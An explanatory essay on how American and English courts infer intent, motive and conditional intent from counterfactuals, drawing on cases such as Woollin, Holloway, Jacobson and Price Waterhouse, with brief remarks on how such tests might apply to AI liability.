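# How courts infer intent from what an actor would have done otherwise, and what AI liability can borrow

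## Intent in law and how courts prove it

In law, intent is the aim or awareness with which a person acts, and many crimes and some civil wrongs require it. Suppose a car mounts a sidewalk and breaks a man's leg. This is an accident if a tire burst, but a serious assault if the driver recognized an old enemy and steered at him. The injury may be the same in both cases, and a photograph of the scene may not show which happened. Lawyers call the mental state that a crime requires its mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind".

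Nobody can observe a mental state, so courts infer it from other facts. To do this, they sometimes ask how the actor would have behaved in different circumstances. If a driver hit a man on the sidewalk, for example, a court might ask whether the driver would have done the same thing if the man had been a stranger, or if the driver had been sure of missing him. Researchers now ask the same kind of question about artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whose makers and users may be liable for the harm these systems cause. How well the method works for AI depends partly on how much it can prove about people.

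### Four mental states

American courts long sorted crimes into "general intent" and "specific intent" crimes. *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020) recounts how critics have attacked these terms as vague and confusing. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, offered replacement terms in the *Model Penal Code*, which has legal force only where a legislature has enacted some version of it. The Pennsylvania General Assembly enacted a version in *General requirements of culpability*, which keeps the Code's definition of acting "purposely" but uses the word "intentionally".

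Under the Code a person acts purposely toward a result when causing it is their "conscious object". In *Borden v. United States* (2021), a Supreme Court case that FindLaw publishes, Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a driver who heads straight for a neighbor he detests, wanting to hit him. A person acts knowingly when aware that the result is practically certain to follow, "whatever his affirmative desire", in the words of her opinion that the American Law Institute (2021) picked out. Kagan's example here is a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going. He would prefer an empty road, but he knows that he will run the person over. (English lawyers call this state oblique intent.)

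Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, but not of a near-certainty. A person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so grossly deviates from how a law-abiding person would behave. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in *Borden*, gave the example of someone who drives at 80 miles per hour through a neighborhood and paralyzes a child whom he neither meant nor expected to hit. Negligence doesn't require awareness. A person is negligent if he should have noticed such a risk but did not, and that failure grossly deviates from reasonable care. A driver who doesn't notice that he is passing a school at closing time might be negligent.

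These definitions concern results. For surrounding facts, such as whether goods are stolen, the Code's test for purpose is less demanding, because the person need only know, believe or hope that the fact exists. Proof of a more culpable state satisfies a statute that requires a lesser one, so a prosecutor who proves purpose has proved recklessness too. If a statute names no mental state, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness.

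The distinction between these mental states can change a prison sentence by years. Charles Borden pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon, which carried a maximum sentence of 10 years. Three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" would have raised the minimum to 15 years, and one of his three was for reckless assault. Five Supreme Court justices held that a reckless offense does not count as a violent felony, four of them because force "against" another person has to be directed at that person.

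The legal definition of "intent" varies. In the Code it means purpose alone. The Third Circuit's *Mental States*, a chapter of model jury instructions from the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, uses a wider definition, under which a defendant acts intentionally if he wanted the result or knew it was practically certain. Federal and state jurors in Philadelphia could therefore hear different definitions.

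### Intent and motive

Motive is what prompts a person to act, and intent is the state of mind with which they act. Someone who poisons an uncle for the inheritance intends to kill him, and the money is the motive. Under the Third Circuit's jury instructions, a bad motive alone does not make a defendant guilty, and a good one does not make him innocent. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) gives an English example in which a man offered a mayor a bribe in order to expose corruption. The court held in 1960 that he had still intended to corrupt a public official, because the corrupt offer was his chosen means.

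Motive still matters as evidence. A juror who sees no reason for the defendant to want the result may doubt that he wanted it, and the Third Circuit has approved of this reasoning. In some fields of law, the claimant must prove the defendant's reason for acting. An employer may generally dismiss a worker for being late but not for being pregnant, though the dismissal is equally deliberate in both cases.

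### Proving a state of mind

On May 26, 2025, Paul Doyle drove a car into crowds at Liverpool Football Club's victory parade. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man jailed for driving his car into Liverpool FC's victory parade crowds* (2025) reports 134 people injured and 31 charges. One charge was for dangerous driving, which he could have committed without wanting to hurt anyone. Another 29 required intent to cause serious injury.

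Doyle told police he had driven in panic. According to GB News' *Liverpool parade attacker who drove car into fans jailed for 21 years*, he claimed to have seen someone with a knife, but officers found no sign of one in the camera footage or from witnesses. They also found no defect in the car and no alcohol or drugs in his system. His own dashboard camera had recorded him swearing at people to move. He pleaded guilty on the second day of his trial, so no jury had to decide what he intended. At sentencing, according to The Independent's *Ex-Royal Marine with violent past drove at Liverpool parade crowds*, Judge Andrew Menary called the story of panic "demonstrably false" and took the swearing as a sign of fury.

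Lawyers call this kind of proof circumstantial because the court infers a further fact from the facts in evidence. No single item in the Doyle case shows what he was thinking. That the car was in working order and the knife was missing rules out innocent explanations, and the swearing fits a guilty one. The only direct account of his state of mind came from Doyle, and it was untrue. This often happens in intent cases, because the defendant is the only witness to his own mental state and usually has the strongest reason to misdescribe it. An English trial judge, whom Ashton quotes, told a jury in the 1980s that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside, so they had to go by what he did, what he said and all the circumstances.

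The Third Circuit's jury instruction on proving intent lets jurors consider what the defendant said, did and failed to do. They may also infer that he intended the natural and probable consequences of his acts, but they are not required to. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), England's highest court treated the natural consequences of an act as intended, whatever the defendant had foreseen. That rule blurred the line between murder and manslaughter, and English law soon abandoned it. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court rejected an instruction that the law "presumes" a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts, because jurors might have thought that the presumption bound them or that the defendant had to disprove it.

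Jurors may infer intent from a failure to brake, but generally not from a defendant's failure to explain himself to the police. In *United States v. Waller* (2011), the trial judge told jurors that they could infer intent from statements the defendant "made or omitted". The Third Circuit reversed the conviction because this wording invited jurors to treat his silence after the police had arrested him and read him his rights as evidence of intent.

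In a criminal case the prosecution must prove the required mental state beyond a reasonable doubt. In a civil case the claimant normally bears the burden of proof, but must show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Americans call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and the English call it the balance of probabilities. For some civil claims, including fraud, many American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence, an intermediate standard. The same emails or video footage can therefore be too weak to convict a person but strong enough to make them pay damages. Sometimes the law puts the burden on the defendant. Under the Model Penal Code, a defendant who says he relied on an official but mistaken statement of the law must prove it by a preponderance of the evidence.

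Civil law also departs further from what a person was actually thinking. In tort, the law of civil wrongs, a person intends harm if they know that it is substantially certain. In contract, private intentions may not count at all. *The Phantom Agent*, by the law scholars Gervais and Nay, cites *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking. The Virginia court held him to what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed. From examples like this, and from the way courts attribute mental states to companies, Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a description of anyone's mind. That seems right for contracts. It is less convincing for ordinary criminal trials, where judges still instruct jurors to decide what was in the defendant's mind, and jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable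 doubt about it.

### What the actor would have done otherwise

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if some fact had been different. Lawyers use counterfactuals frequently, usually with the phrase "but for", which they apply to two separate questions.

To decide whether an act caused a harm, courts ask whether the harm would have happened but for the act. If a pedestrian would have been unhurt had a driver not swerved, the swerve caused the injury. This is true whether the driver swerved from malice or because a tire burst, so the test does not show what the driver intended.

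The other question is whether a reason caused an act. Would the driver have swerved if he had not hated the man on the sidewalk? The answer bears directly on what the driver was trying to do. Either kind of cause can be present without the other. For example, seventeen of the charges against Doyle were for attempts, which require an intent to cause serious injury but do not require that the injury occur.

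Legal tests that bear on intent can be sorted by what is changed in the hypothetical. In some, it is the outcome. If the pedestrian were not in the road, Kagan's getaway driver would follow the same line at the same speed, because he is only trying to escape. If the neighbor were not there, the other driver, who is aiming at a neighbor he detests, would have no reason to go that way. Both drivers knew they would hit someone, so only the hypothetical distinguishes the first driver's knowledge from the second's purpose. This group also includes questions about conditional intent, where a person means to do something only if a condition arises.

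Other tests keep the facts the same but remove one of the actor's possible reasons. A court hearing a discrimination claim may ask whether the employer would have dismissed the same worker, with the same record of lateness, if she had not been pregnant.

We can also imagine that the actor had known something different. Suppose someone had warned Kavanaugh's speeding driver that a child was about to step into the road. If he would have braked, he was reckless but did not mean to hit her. If he would have driven on, he was more indifferent than the facts alone show. Changing what the actor knew matters in a different way when a person suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it, which courts call willful blindness.

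Courts rarely describe their tests this way. The Third Circuit's instruction directs jurors to consider what the defendant said and did, and does not ask them to imagine him in different circumstances. But the sorting shows that otherwise scattered doctrines all draw on the actor's counterfactual responsiveness, meaning whether and how their conduct would change if one feature of the situation were different.

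Responsiveness is evidence of intent, not its legal definition, and either can exist without the other. A getaway driver might find the detested neighbor in his path and be delighted to run him over. He would have driven the same way on an empty road, but hitting the neighbor was still a conscious object. Conversely, a driver who catches sight of an old enemy, starts in fright and jerks the wheel would not have swerved if that man had not been there, but he aimed at nothing, and the Model Penal Code does not count a reflex as a voluntary act.

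The altered situation never happened, so courts look for real conduct that resembles it. Before Doyle reached the crowds he was already speeding and running red lights, according to the Crown Prosecution Service, which suggests that he needed no threat to drive that way. Later, he kept revving the engine with people trapped under the car, so knowing about the harm did not stop him. This is good evidence against panic, but weaker evidence that he wanted to injure people, as opposed to knowing that he would. The prosecutor James Allison said that Doyle meant to cause serious harm, but also that he "just wanted to get down that road", and an empty road would have served that wish better. The guilty plea did not depend on the difference, because English law allows a jury to find intent where the defendant knew that serious injury was virtually certain.

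### The AI vocabulary

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behavior comes from training rather than from rules written by its developer, the company that builds it. An automatic procedure first adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts a vast body of text well. Further training then reinforces the answers and actions that score highly by the developer's standards. A prompt is the text that the model receives, including any standing instructions. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a company's email, to carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Many models write out reasoning before they answer or act, but this reasoning does not necessarily match the computation that produced the result. The deployer is whoever puts the system to use, such as a bank that runs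 a model on loan applications, and one company may be both developer and deployer. Ashton argued in 2021 that investigators could inspect the inside of an algorithm, which no jury can do with a person's mind. Gervais and Nay are less hopeful about current systems, whose decision processes they describe as opaque even to their designers. But an investigator with access to a model can change one fact in the prompt, run the model again and compare what it does.

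## Purpose and conditional intent

We can also tell Kagan's two drivers apart by how each would react if the victim escaped. The driver who detests his neighbor would be disappointed and might turn around and try again, while the getaway driver would be relieved.

### The test of failure

Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, calls this the test of failure. On this test, a person intends a result if they would count their action as a failure had the result not followed. The philosopher Anthony Kenny's version asks whether the actor's purpose would have been frustrated. (Computer scientists have since written formal versions for AI systems.)

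The test explains why an actor can intend a result that is unlikely or that he doesn't enjoy. Ashton borrows the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss. A miss would still be a failure, so if the bullet hits, he intended the death. Similarly, a patient doesn't look forward to having a bad tooth pulled, but the visit would fail if the tooth stayed in, so he intends the extraction. He does not aim at the pain, because a painless visit would not fail.

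The same reasoning applies to a means the actor regrets. The man who bribed a mayor may have been sorry to do it, but his plan would have failed without the bribe.

The wording of the question also matters when a result is a means to an end. Suppose a nephew poisons his uncle for the inheritance, but the uncle recovers and, touched by the nephew's visits to his bedside, gives him the money anyway. The nephew might not call the episode a failure, since he has what he wanted, but he still tried to kill his uncle. The test gives the right answer only if we ask about the plan as he made it, which depended on the death, and ignore the luck that got him the money.

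### Deaths that the actor did not want

The Law Commission, which reviews English law, has used an example that Ashton repeats. A man puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance money. He has nothing against the passengers, but knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Suppose that he has insured the cargo. If the explosion destroyed the cargo and every passenger miraculously survived, he could still make his claim, and his plan would have succeeded. He therefore did not intend the deaths, according to the test of failure. (Had he insured the life of one passenger, he would have intended that death but not the others.)

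This is a fair description of what the bomber wanted. But if murder required purpose, he would also be not guilty of murder. English law avoids that result with the virtual-certainty rule that applied to Doyle.

English judges took decades to settle on that threshold. In a 1975 case a woman had burned down her rival's house and killed the rival's children. Three of the five judges in the House of Lords, then England's highest court, upheld her murder conviction, but each applied a different test. One required her to have foreseen serious harm as highly probable, another as probable, and the third as a serious risk. In 1986 the Court of Appeal heard a similar case, *Nedrick*, and proposed virtual certainty instead.

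The House of Lords approved that wording in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). A father had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that the father had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge first gave jurors the *Nedrick* direction, but the next day he told them that they could find intent if the father had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The jury convicted the father of murder. Lord Steyn held that the judge's phrase had blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and the Lords substituted a conviction for manslaughter.

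Lawyers can still argue about whether foresight of a virtual certainty *is* intent or only permits jurors to find it. Lord Steyn wrote that a result foreseen as virtually certain "is an intended result". The direction is worded more cautiously, in terms of when jurors are *not* entitled to find intent. The Lords also changed its verb from "infer" to "find", which makes foresight look less like evidence of a further mental state. The Court of Appeal explained in 2004 that the direction helps prosecutors fill a gap in the rare cases where a defendant killed without the purpose of causing death or serious injury.

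The gap does not close completely. If a terrorist's bomb kills an officer who is trying to defuse it, the terrorist may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. Lord Steyn accepted that this might be manslaughter rather than murder, and noted that a judge can impose a life sentence for either. An unreliable bomb raises another difficulty, because if the device on the plane has only a one-in-ten chance of exploding, the deaths are unlikely when the man plants it. In 1993 the Law Commission proposed asking what he knew would happen in the ordinary course of events *if he succeeded* in his purpose. He meets that test, since he knows that the passengers will die if the bomb explodes.

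Some foreseen injuries should not count as intended. The legal scholar J.C. Smith imagined a father who throws his child out of a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause grievous injury but the fire would kill the child. Smith argued that a person cannot obliquely intend a result that he is acting to avoid. If virtual certainty alone established intent, courts would treat this father more harshly than the one in *Woollin*, who foresaw less.

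### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Some rules require proof of purpose. Helen Feeney worked for the state of Massachusetts for 12 years and passed several civil service exams for better jobs. Each time, the state ranked her below male veterans with lower scores, because a statute put every veteran who passed ahead of everyone else. About 98% of the state's veterans were men. Feeney argued that the statute denied women their constitutional right to equal protection of the laws. But the statute applied to veterans of either sex, so she had to show that the legislature had a discriminatory purpose.

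A lower-court judge who sided with Feeney thought the effect on women was too inevitable to be unintended: "if tails is up, heads must be down." The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her, seven to two, in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Justice Potter Stewart agreed that the legislators must have known most veterans were men. But he held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a course at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," its effects on a group. An English jury applying *Woollin* could have found intent on these facts.

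The history of the preference comes close to a real test of failure. Massachusetts adopted its first valid absolute preference for veterans in 1896, mainly to help aging survivors of the Civil War. That year 2,031 men applied for civil service positions, and only 32 of them were veterans. The preference can have kept very few women out of jobs, and the legislators wanted it anyway. This is decent evidence that excluding women was not the original purpose. It is weaker evidence about later legislators, who kept and extended the preference after two world wars had made its effect on women severe. Stewart's test also applies to them, because a legislature can discriminate by reaffirming an old law.

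Justice John Paul Stevens, concurring, noted that the preference disadvantaged 1,867,000 men as well as 2,954,000 women. He reasoned that a legislature that wanted to favor men would hardly have chosen such a rule. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, replied that lawmakers often have several reasons at once, so wanting to help veterans did not rule out also wanting to hold women back. He pointed out that until 1971 the statute had exempted jobs "especially calling for women", which were mostly low-grade clerical ones. He also thought the state could have rewarded veterans with less harm to women, such as by giving them extra points on the exam. Because the effect was so lopsided, he would have made the state prove that sex played no part.

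The U.S. Supreme Court majority still treated foresight as evidence of intent, accepting in a footnote that such an inevitable effect supports "a strong inference" that the legislature desired it. The inference failed here because the legislature's legitimate aim explained the effect and the statute's history was evidence against an intent to discriminate.

### A plan to shoot if the driver resists

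A carjacker usually hopes that the driver will hand over the keys. If the driver does, the carjacker gets everything he came for without hurting anyone, so under the test of failure he does not seem to intend an injury. Yet he may have firmly decided to shoot a driver who refuses, and that decision is a conditional intent.

In *Holloway v. U.S.*, the federal government's brief in the leading case, Waxman, Robinson and colleagues describe three thefts in October 1994. François Holloway and Vernon Lennon followed drivers until they parked, and Lennon then pointed a revolver at them and demanded their keys. One driver, aged 69, first handed over his house keys, and Lennon told him, "I am going to shoot." Another hesitated, and Holloway punched him in the face. Lennon did not fire at anyone. He later pleaded guilty and testified that he had planned to steal the cars without hurting anyone, but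 would have used the gun if a driver had given him "a hard time".

The federal carjacking statute originally required the offender to possess a firearm. In 1994 Congress replaced this with a requirement that he take the car "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". The trial judge told jurors that Holloway had this intent if he meant to kill or seriously harm any driver who refused to give up the car. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to concurrent terms of 151 months in prison for each carjacking, plus much longer terms for using a gun.

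Seven justices upheld the convictions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holloway v. United States* (1999). Justice Stevens reasoned that the statute concerns the offender's state of mind when he demands or takes the car. If at that moment he has decided to shoot a driver who refuses, he has the forbidden intent, whatever the driver then does. Requiring an unconditional intent would also have excluded most of the carjackings that Congress wanted to punish. Stevens relied on a 1912 Illinois case in which a union organizer pointed a gun at a worker and threatened to kill him unless he took off his overalls and quit work. The worker complied, but the organizer was still guilty of assault with intent to kill, because a defendant can't escape liability by offering his victim a choice he has no right to impose.

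Under the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose counts as intent unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. Waxman and colleagues give two examples from a treatise. A man who takes someone's property, meaning to return it if his dying aunt leaves him a fortune, is a thief. A man who takes property when he is unsure who owns it, meaning to keep it only if it turns out to be his, is not a thief.

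Justice Antonin Scalia objected that people don't ordinarily use the word "intent" this way. If a friend is seriously ill, we say that we will go to his funeral if he dies, not that we intend to go to his funeral next week. For Scalia, an intent is something a person seeks to bring about, and nobody seeks what he hopes will not happen. He also imagined a man who buys cocaine for himself and assures his wife that they could always resell it in an emergency. If conditional intent is enough, this man possesses drugs "with intent to distribute", a more serious crime than possession. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented separately, finding no legal tradition on conditional intent settled enough for Congress to have relied on.

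Scalia seems right about ordinary English, and the cocaine example suggests that courts shouldn't read conditional intent into every statute. His case against punishing Holloway is weaker, because a carjacker's readiness to shoot makes his threat real, while the cocaine buyer's fallback has little to do with why drug possession is a crime.

Holloway was convicted of helping to take three cars by force, not of shootings that never took place. The conditional plan was the mental element of that crime. Someone who resolves to shoot any driver who refuses to hand over a car, but then stays home, has not committed a carjacking.

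The hypothetical is harder to use because people change their minds. Stevens described what the government must prove in two ways that do not quite match: that the defendant *would have* at least attempted to kill or seriously harm the driver if necessary, and that he *possessed the intent* to do so when he took the car. A man who had resolved to shoot if necessary might lose his nerve when the driver screams, so he had the conditional intent but would not have carried it out. Another might panic and fire even though he had no such intent when he took the car. The second formulation is better because Stevens focused on the moment of the taking. What the carjacker would have done is evidence of what he had decided, but it can mislead.

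### Proving what never happened

Scalia thought juries would struggle to determine conditional intent. He wrote that it is hard enough to establish a defendant's actual intent without also asking what the defendant planned to do if something happened that he hoped to avoid and may never have considered. Few prosecutors have a witness who, like Lennon, testifies to what he would have done. Even Lennon, who held the gun, was describing his own readiness to shoot rather than Holloway's intent.

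Later cases show what prosecutors use instead. Kenneth Bailey was running from the police in Durham, North Carolina, in 2014 when he came upon Devin Watkins sitting in a pickup truck. Bailey offered to pay for a ride. When Watkins refused, Bailey climbed in behind him, pressed something "hard and cold" to his neck and told him to drive. Watkins jumped out, convinced that he was about to die. A jury convicted Bailey of carjacking, but the Fourth Circuit ordered an acquittal in *United States of America v. Kenneth Lee Bailey, Jr* (2016). No witness had seen a weapon, and Bailey had not said that he would hurt anyone. *Holloway* had already established that a bluff is not enough. The judges accepted that Bailey's dangerous driving before and after the theft showed desperation, but they did not accept that it showed a decision to harm Watkins. Watkins's fear did not prove such a decision either,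 since nearly any robbery victim is frightened.

Michael Boyer robbed a driver in Philadelphia in 2022 with only a BB gun, which he pulled partly out of a bag. When the driver's friend, who had hinted that he was armed himself, reached for his own bag, Boyer asked whether he was trying to get shot. Boyer argued that he had used no force and had even let the driver fetch a backpack from the car. The Third Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States of America v. Michael Boyer* (2024) because jurors could reasonably have concluded that he would have used the BB gun as a club if the driver had struggled. In *United States v. Fekete*, another federal appeals court upheld a conviction even though the defendant had touched nobody and made no explicit threat, and there was no direct evidence that his gun was loaded.

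A weapon shows that the defendant could have carried out the threat, which is some evidence that he meant to. His response to slight resistance is often more informative, because the condition for carrying out the threat has begun to be met. Boyer threatened to shoot when someone reached for a bag. Holloway punched a victim who hesitated for a moment, though the same incident can be read in his favor, because Lennon had a revolver and did not fire it. None of these rulings establishes what the defendant would have done. An appeals court asks only whether a rational juror could have found the intent beyond a reasonable doubt, so Boyer and Fekete may both have been bluffing despite their convictions.

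### Without the government's letters

Entrapment is a defense for people whom government agents have induced to commit a crime. It is available even to defendants who meant to do what they did, as they usually did. The dispute is over whether the defendant was already disposed to commit the crime, so courts consider what he would have done without the government's inducement.

In 1984, Keith Jacobson, a 56-year-old Nebraska farmer, legally ordered two magazines containing photographs of nude boys. He testified that he had expected pictures of adults. Congress then made it a crime to receive sexually explicit depictions of children by mail, and postal inspectors found his name on the bookstore's mailing list. From January 1985, two government agencies wrote to him under the names of five invented organizations and a fictitious pen pal. Some of the letters asked about his sexual tastes, and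 others denounced censorship and invited him to support sexual freedom. After 26 months of these mailings, he ordered an illegal magazine, and agents arrested him when it arrived. In his house they found the 1984 magazines and the government's mailings, but nothing else to suggest an interest in child pornography.

In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Keith Jacobson's conviction by five votes to four. Prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he was disposed to commit the crime before agents first approached him. His 1984 magazine order was poor evidence of this, because a willingness to buy something legal does not show a willingness to break the law. His answers to the agents' letters were also poor evidence. Justice Byron White accepted that Jacobson had become ready to offend by 1987, but the government had not shown that this readiness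 arose independently of its own campaign.

White asked whether Jacobson would have bought the magazine if the government had offered it without first persuading him. The hypothetical keeps the offer because a predisposed person may never get an opportunity on his own. A man may be ready to buy drugs for years and never meet a dealer. Agents may therefore supply an opportunity, and a defendant who accepts it promptly has shown his predisposition. White thought that Jacobson would probably not have been entitled to an entrapment instruction if he had ordered illegal material at the first offer. Researchers who stage temptations for AI systems also have to separate opportunity from persuasion.

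After 26 months of letters, nobody could observe how Jacobson would have behaved without them, so the best evidence had to come from before January 1985. *Entrapment*, a passage in the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, argues that a defendant's later crimes should also be admissible if they were independent of the government's attention.

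## But-for tests of motive

In *Jacobson*, the justices considered what the same man would have done without the government's letters. Courts apply the but-for test in disputes about dismissals and promotions when the employer may have had both lawful and unlawful reasons.

### The teacher who called a radio station

Fred Doyle (a different Doyle from the Liverpool driver) taught in Mt. Healthy, Ohio, on short contracts without tenure. From early 1970 he got into several disputes. After a colleague slapped him during an argument, Doyle pressed for the colleague to be punished until the school suspended them both. He quarreled with cafeteria staff over how much spaghetti they had served him, called students "sons of bitches" and made an obscene gesture at two girls. In February 1971 the principal sent teachers a memo about how to dress. Doyle passed its contents to a disc jockey in Cincinnati,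 who reported the dress code as news.

About a month later the school board decided not to rehire Doyle. When he asked why, the superintendent wrote that Doyle lacked tact, and gave the radio call and the obscene gesture as examples. The trial judge held that the First Amendment protected the call. Because the call had played a "substantial part" in the decision, he ordered the board to rehire Doyle.

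In *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court thought the judge's rule went too far. Justice William Rehnquist pointed out that it could leave an employee better off for having spoken. A teacher whose record was bad enough to cost him his job could keep it by doing something protected and dramatic, which the board would inevitably have in mind when it decided whether to keep him. Rehnquist wanted to put the employee in the same position as if he had stayed silent.

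Under his procedure, the employee must first show that the Constitution protected his speech and that the speech was a "motivating factor" in the decision. The superintendent's letter made this easy for Doyle. The burden then passes to the employer, whose same-decision defense requires proof by a preponderance of the evidence that it would have made the same decision if the employee had never spoken.

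The defense depends on what the employer *would* have done, which may differ from what it *could* have done. Because Doyle had no tenure, the board could have let him go for no reason. The trial judge had found that the board had independent grounds for doing so, but Rehnquist could not tell whether the judge meant that it would have acted on them, so the justices sent the case back for an answer. The board eventually won, and an appeals court affirmed in 1982.

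### Who has to prove the hypothetical

Ann Hopkins, a senior manager at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, came up for partnership in 1982. She had played a key role in winning a contract worth $25 million, and no other candidate had a comparable record of bringing in major work. She was the only woman among 88 candidates, at a firm where seven of the 662 partners were women. The firm admitted 47 candidates and deferred its decision on Hopkins. Her supporters and opponents agreed that she could be harsh with staff, and the trial judge accepted that this was a genuine concern. But one partner advised "a course at charm school", and the partner who explained the decision to her told her to walk, talk and dress "more femininely".

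Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate "because of" sex, race, color, religion or national origin. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the firm argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that Hopkins had to prove the decision would have been different without discrimination. Hopkins argued that the firm was liable if her sex had played any part. Justice William Brennan, writing for four justices, took a position between them, relying on *Mt. Healthy*. Hopkins had to prove that her sex was a motivating factor. The firm could then avoid liability by proving, by a preponderance of the evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. Brennan thought this fair because an employer that mixes a forbidden reason with lawful ones creates the risk that nobody can separate them.

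Two more justices agreed that the burden should shift in this case. One of them, Sandra Day O'Connor, would have shifted it only when the employee had direct evidence that the decision-makers relied substantially on a forbidden trait. The case went back to the trial judge, who found in 1990 that the firm had not proved its defense and ordered it to make Hopkins a partner.

Since the Civil Rights Act of 1991, an employee can prove a violation by showing that one of Title VII's five protected traits was a motivating factor in the employer's decision, even if the employer also had other reasons. The same-decision defense now only limits the remedies. If the employer proves it would have made the same decision anyway, a court can still order it to change its conduct and pay the employee's legal fees, but cannot award damages or reinstatement. In *Desert Palace v. Costa* (2003), the Supreme Court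 unanimously held that employees do not need direct evidence to use this rule and that circumstantial evidence can be enough.

The 1991 Act did not add a motivating-factor rule to the separate statute on age discrimination. Jack Gross, aged 54, sued an insurance company that had reassigned him and given many of his duties to a younger colleague. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), five justices held that an employee who alleges age discrimination must prove but-for causation, and that the burden never shifts to the employer. Four years later, in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar*, five justices applied the same rule to workers who say that an employer punished them for complaining of discrimination. Title VII also bans such retaliation, but its motivating-factor clause lists only the five traits. Justice Anthony Kennedy worried, much as Rehnquist had, that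 an employee who expects to lose his job for poor work might make an unfounded complaint and then call the dismissal retaliation.

But-for causation is harder to prove than a motivating factor, but the forbidden reason need not be the only one, or even the main one. Justice Neil Gorsuch relied on this in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), where six justices held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates because of sex. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, quote his instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Suppose an employer fires a man who is attracted to men, but keeps a woman who is attracted to men and is otherwise just like him. The man would have kept his job if he had been a woman, and also if he had not been attracted to men, so his sex and his attraction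 to men are both but-for causes of the dismissal.

Some statutes are more favorable to employees. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a whistleblower at a public company need only show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then prove its same-decision defense by clear and convincing evidence. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the whistleblower does not also have to prove "retaliatory intent".

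The Court returned to Title VII in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a straight woman, said her employer had favored gay colleagues. The lower courts had required extra evidence from her because she belonged to a majority group, and the justices unanimously rejected that requirement. They did not change the but-for and motivating-factor standards. But Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, criticized the *McDonnell Douglas* framework, which courts have used since 1973 when an employee has only circumstantial evidence. The employee presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer gives a lawful reason, and the employee tries to prove this reason is a pretext. The burden of proving discrimination stays with the employee throughout, as the U.S. Department of Justice explained in its *Desert Palace* brief.

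### Two sufficient reasons

Suppose a manager dismisses anyone who is late ten times in a month. He also dismisses any employee who becomes pregnant, which Title VII treats as sex discrimination. One of his employees is pregnant and has been late ten times this month, and he dismisses her with both facts in mind.

An employer who dismisses a pregnant employee might have dismissed her for lateness even if she had not been pregnant, and for being pregnant even if she had been punctual. In that case neither reason passes the but-for test, so the test taken literally implies that neither caused the dismissal, even though she would have kept her job if both had been absent.

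Brennan made the same point in *Price Waterhouse* with two physical forces, either of which would have moved an object alone. He thought it absurd to conclude that neither caused the motion. Under his alternative test, sex was a motivating factor if the employer, asked for its reasons at the moment of the decision, would have included the employee's sex in a truthful answer. The manager's truthful answer would include the pregnancy, so the employee passes this test. Brennan insisted that his question was not really hypothetical, because it identifies the employer's actual reasons and doesn't ask what would have happened without one of them.

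Her remedy depends on the statute. Under *Price Waterhouse*, the employer would have avoided liability by proving that the manager would have dismissed her for lateness alone. Since 1991, an employer that proves this is still liable but does not owe damages. If the manager's forbidden reason had been her age, she would lose under *Gross*, because she could not prove that she would otherwise have kept her job.

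The 1991 compromise seems reasonable as compensation, since the employee would have lost her job anyway, but it is a weaker deterrent, because a manager with a forbidden policy owes little if the employees he fires under it were also late. Bavli (2020), in *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law*, criticizes both the but-for and motivating-factor standards and turns to a test that tort scholars developed for cases with several sufficient causes. Under that test, a reason is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of existing conditions that was enough to produce the result. The pregnancy counts as a cause because, together with the manager's policy on pregnancy, it was enough for a dismissal, and the policy would not have applied without it.

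A reason may have influenced a decision even if the decision would have been the same without it, because another reason could have produced the same result.

### Directors with mixed purposes

English company law has a similar problem. Directors must use each power only for its proper purpose, but boards often act for several purposes at once.

In 2013 the directors of JKX, an oil and gas company, believed that two shareholders, Eclairs and Glengary, were trying to take control of it without paying a proper price. Together the two held 39% of the shares. JKX's constitution let the board suspend the votes of shareholders who gave false answers to questions about who had an interest in their shares. Six days before the annual meeting, the board decided that the two shareholders' answers were inadequate and suspended their votes. The power's proper purpose was to extract information, but the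 trial judge found that most of the directors who voted had wanted to stop Eclairs and Glengary from defeating the board's resolutions.

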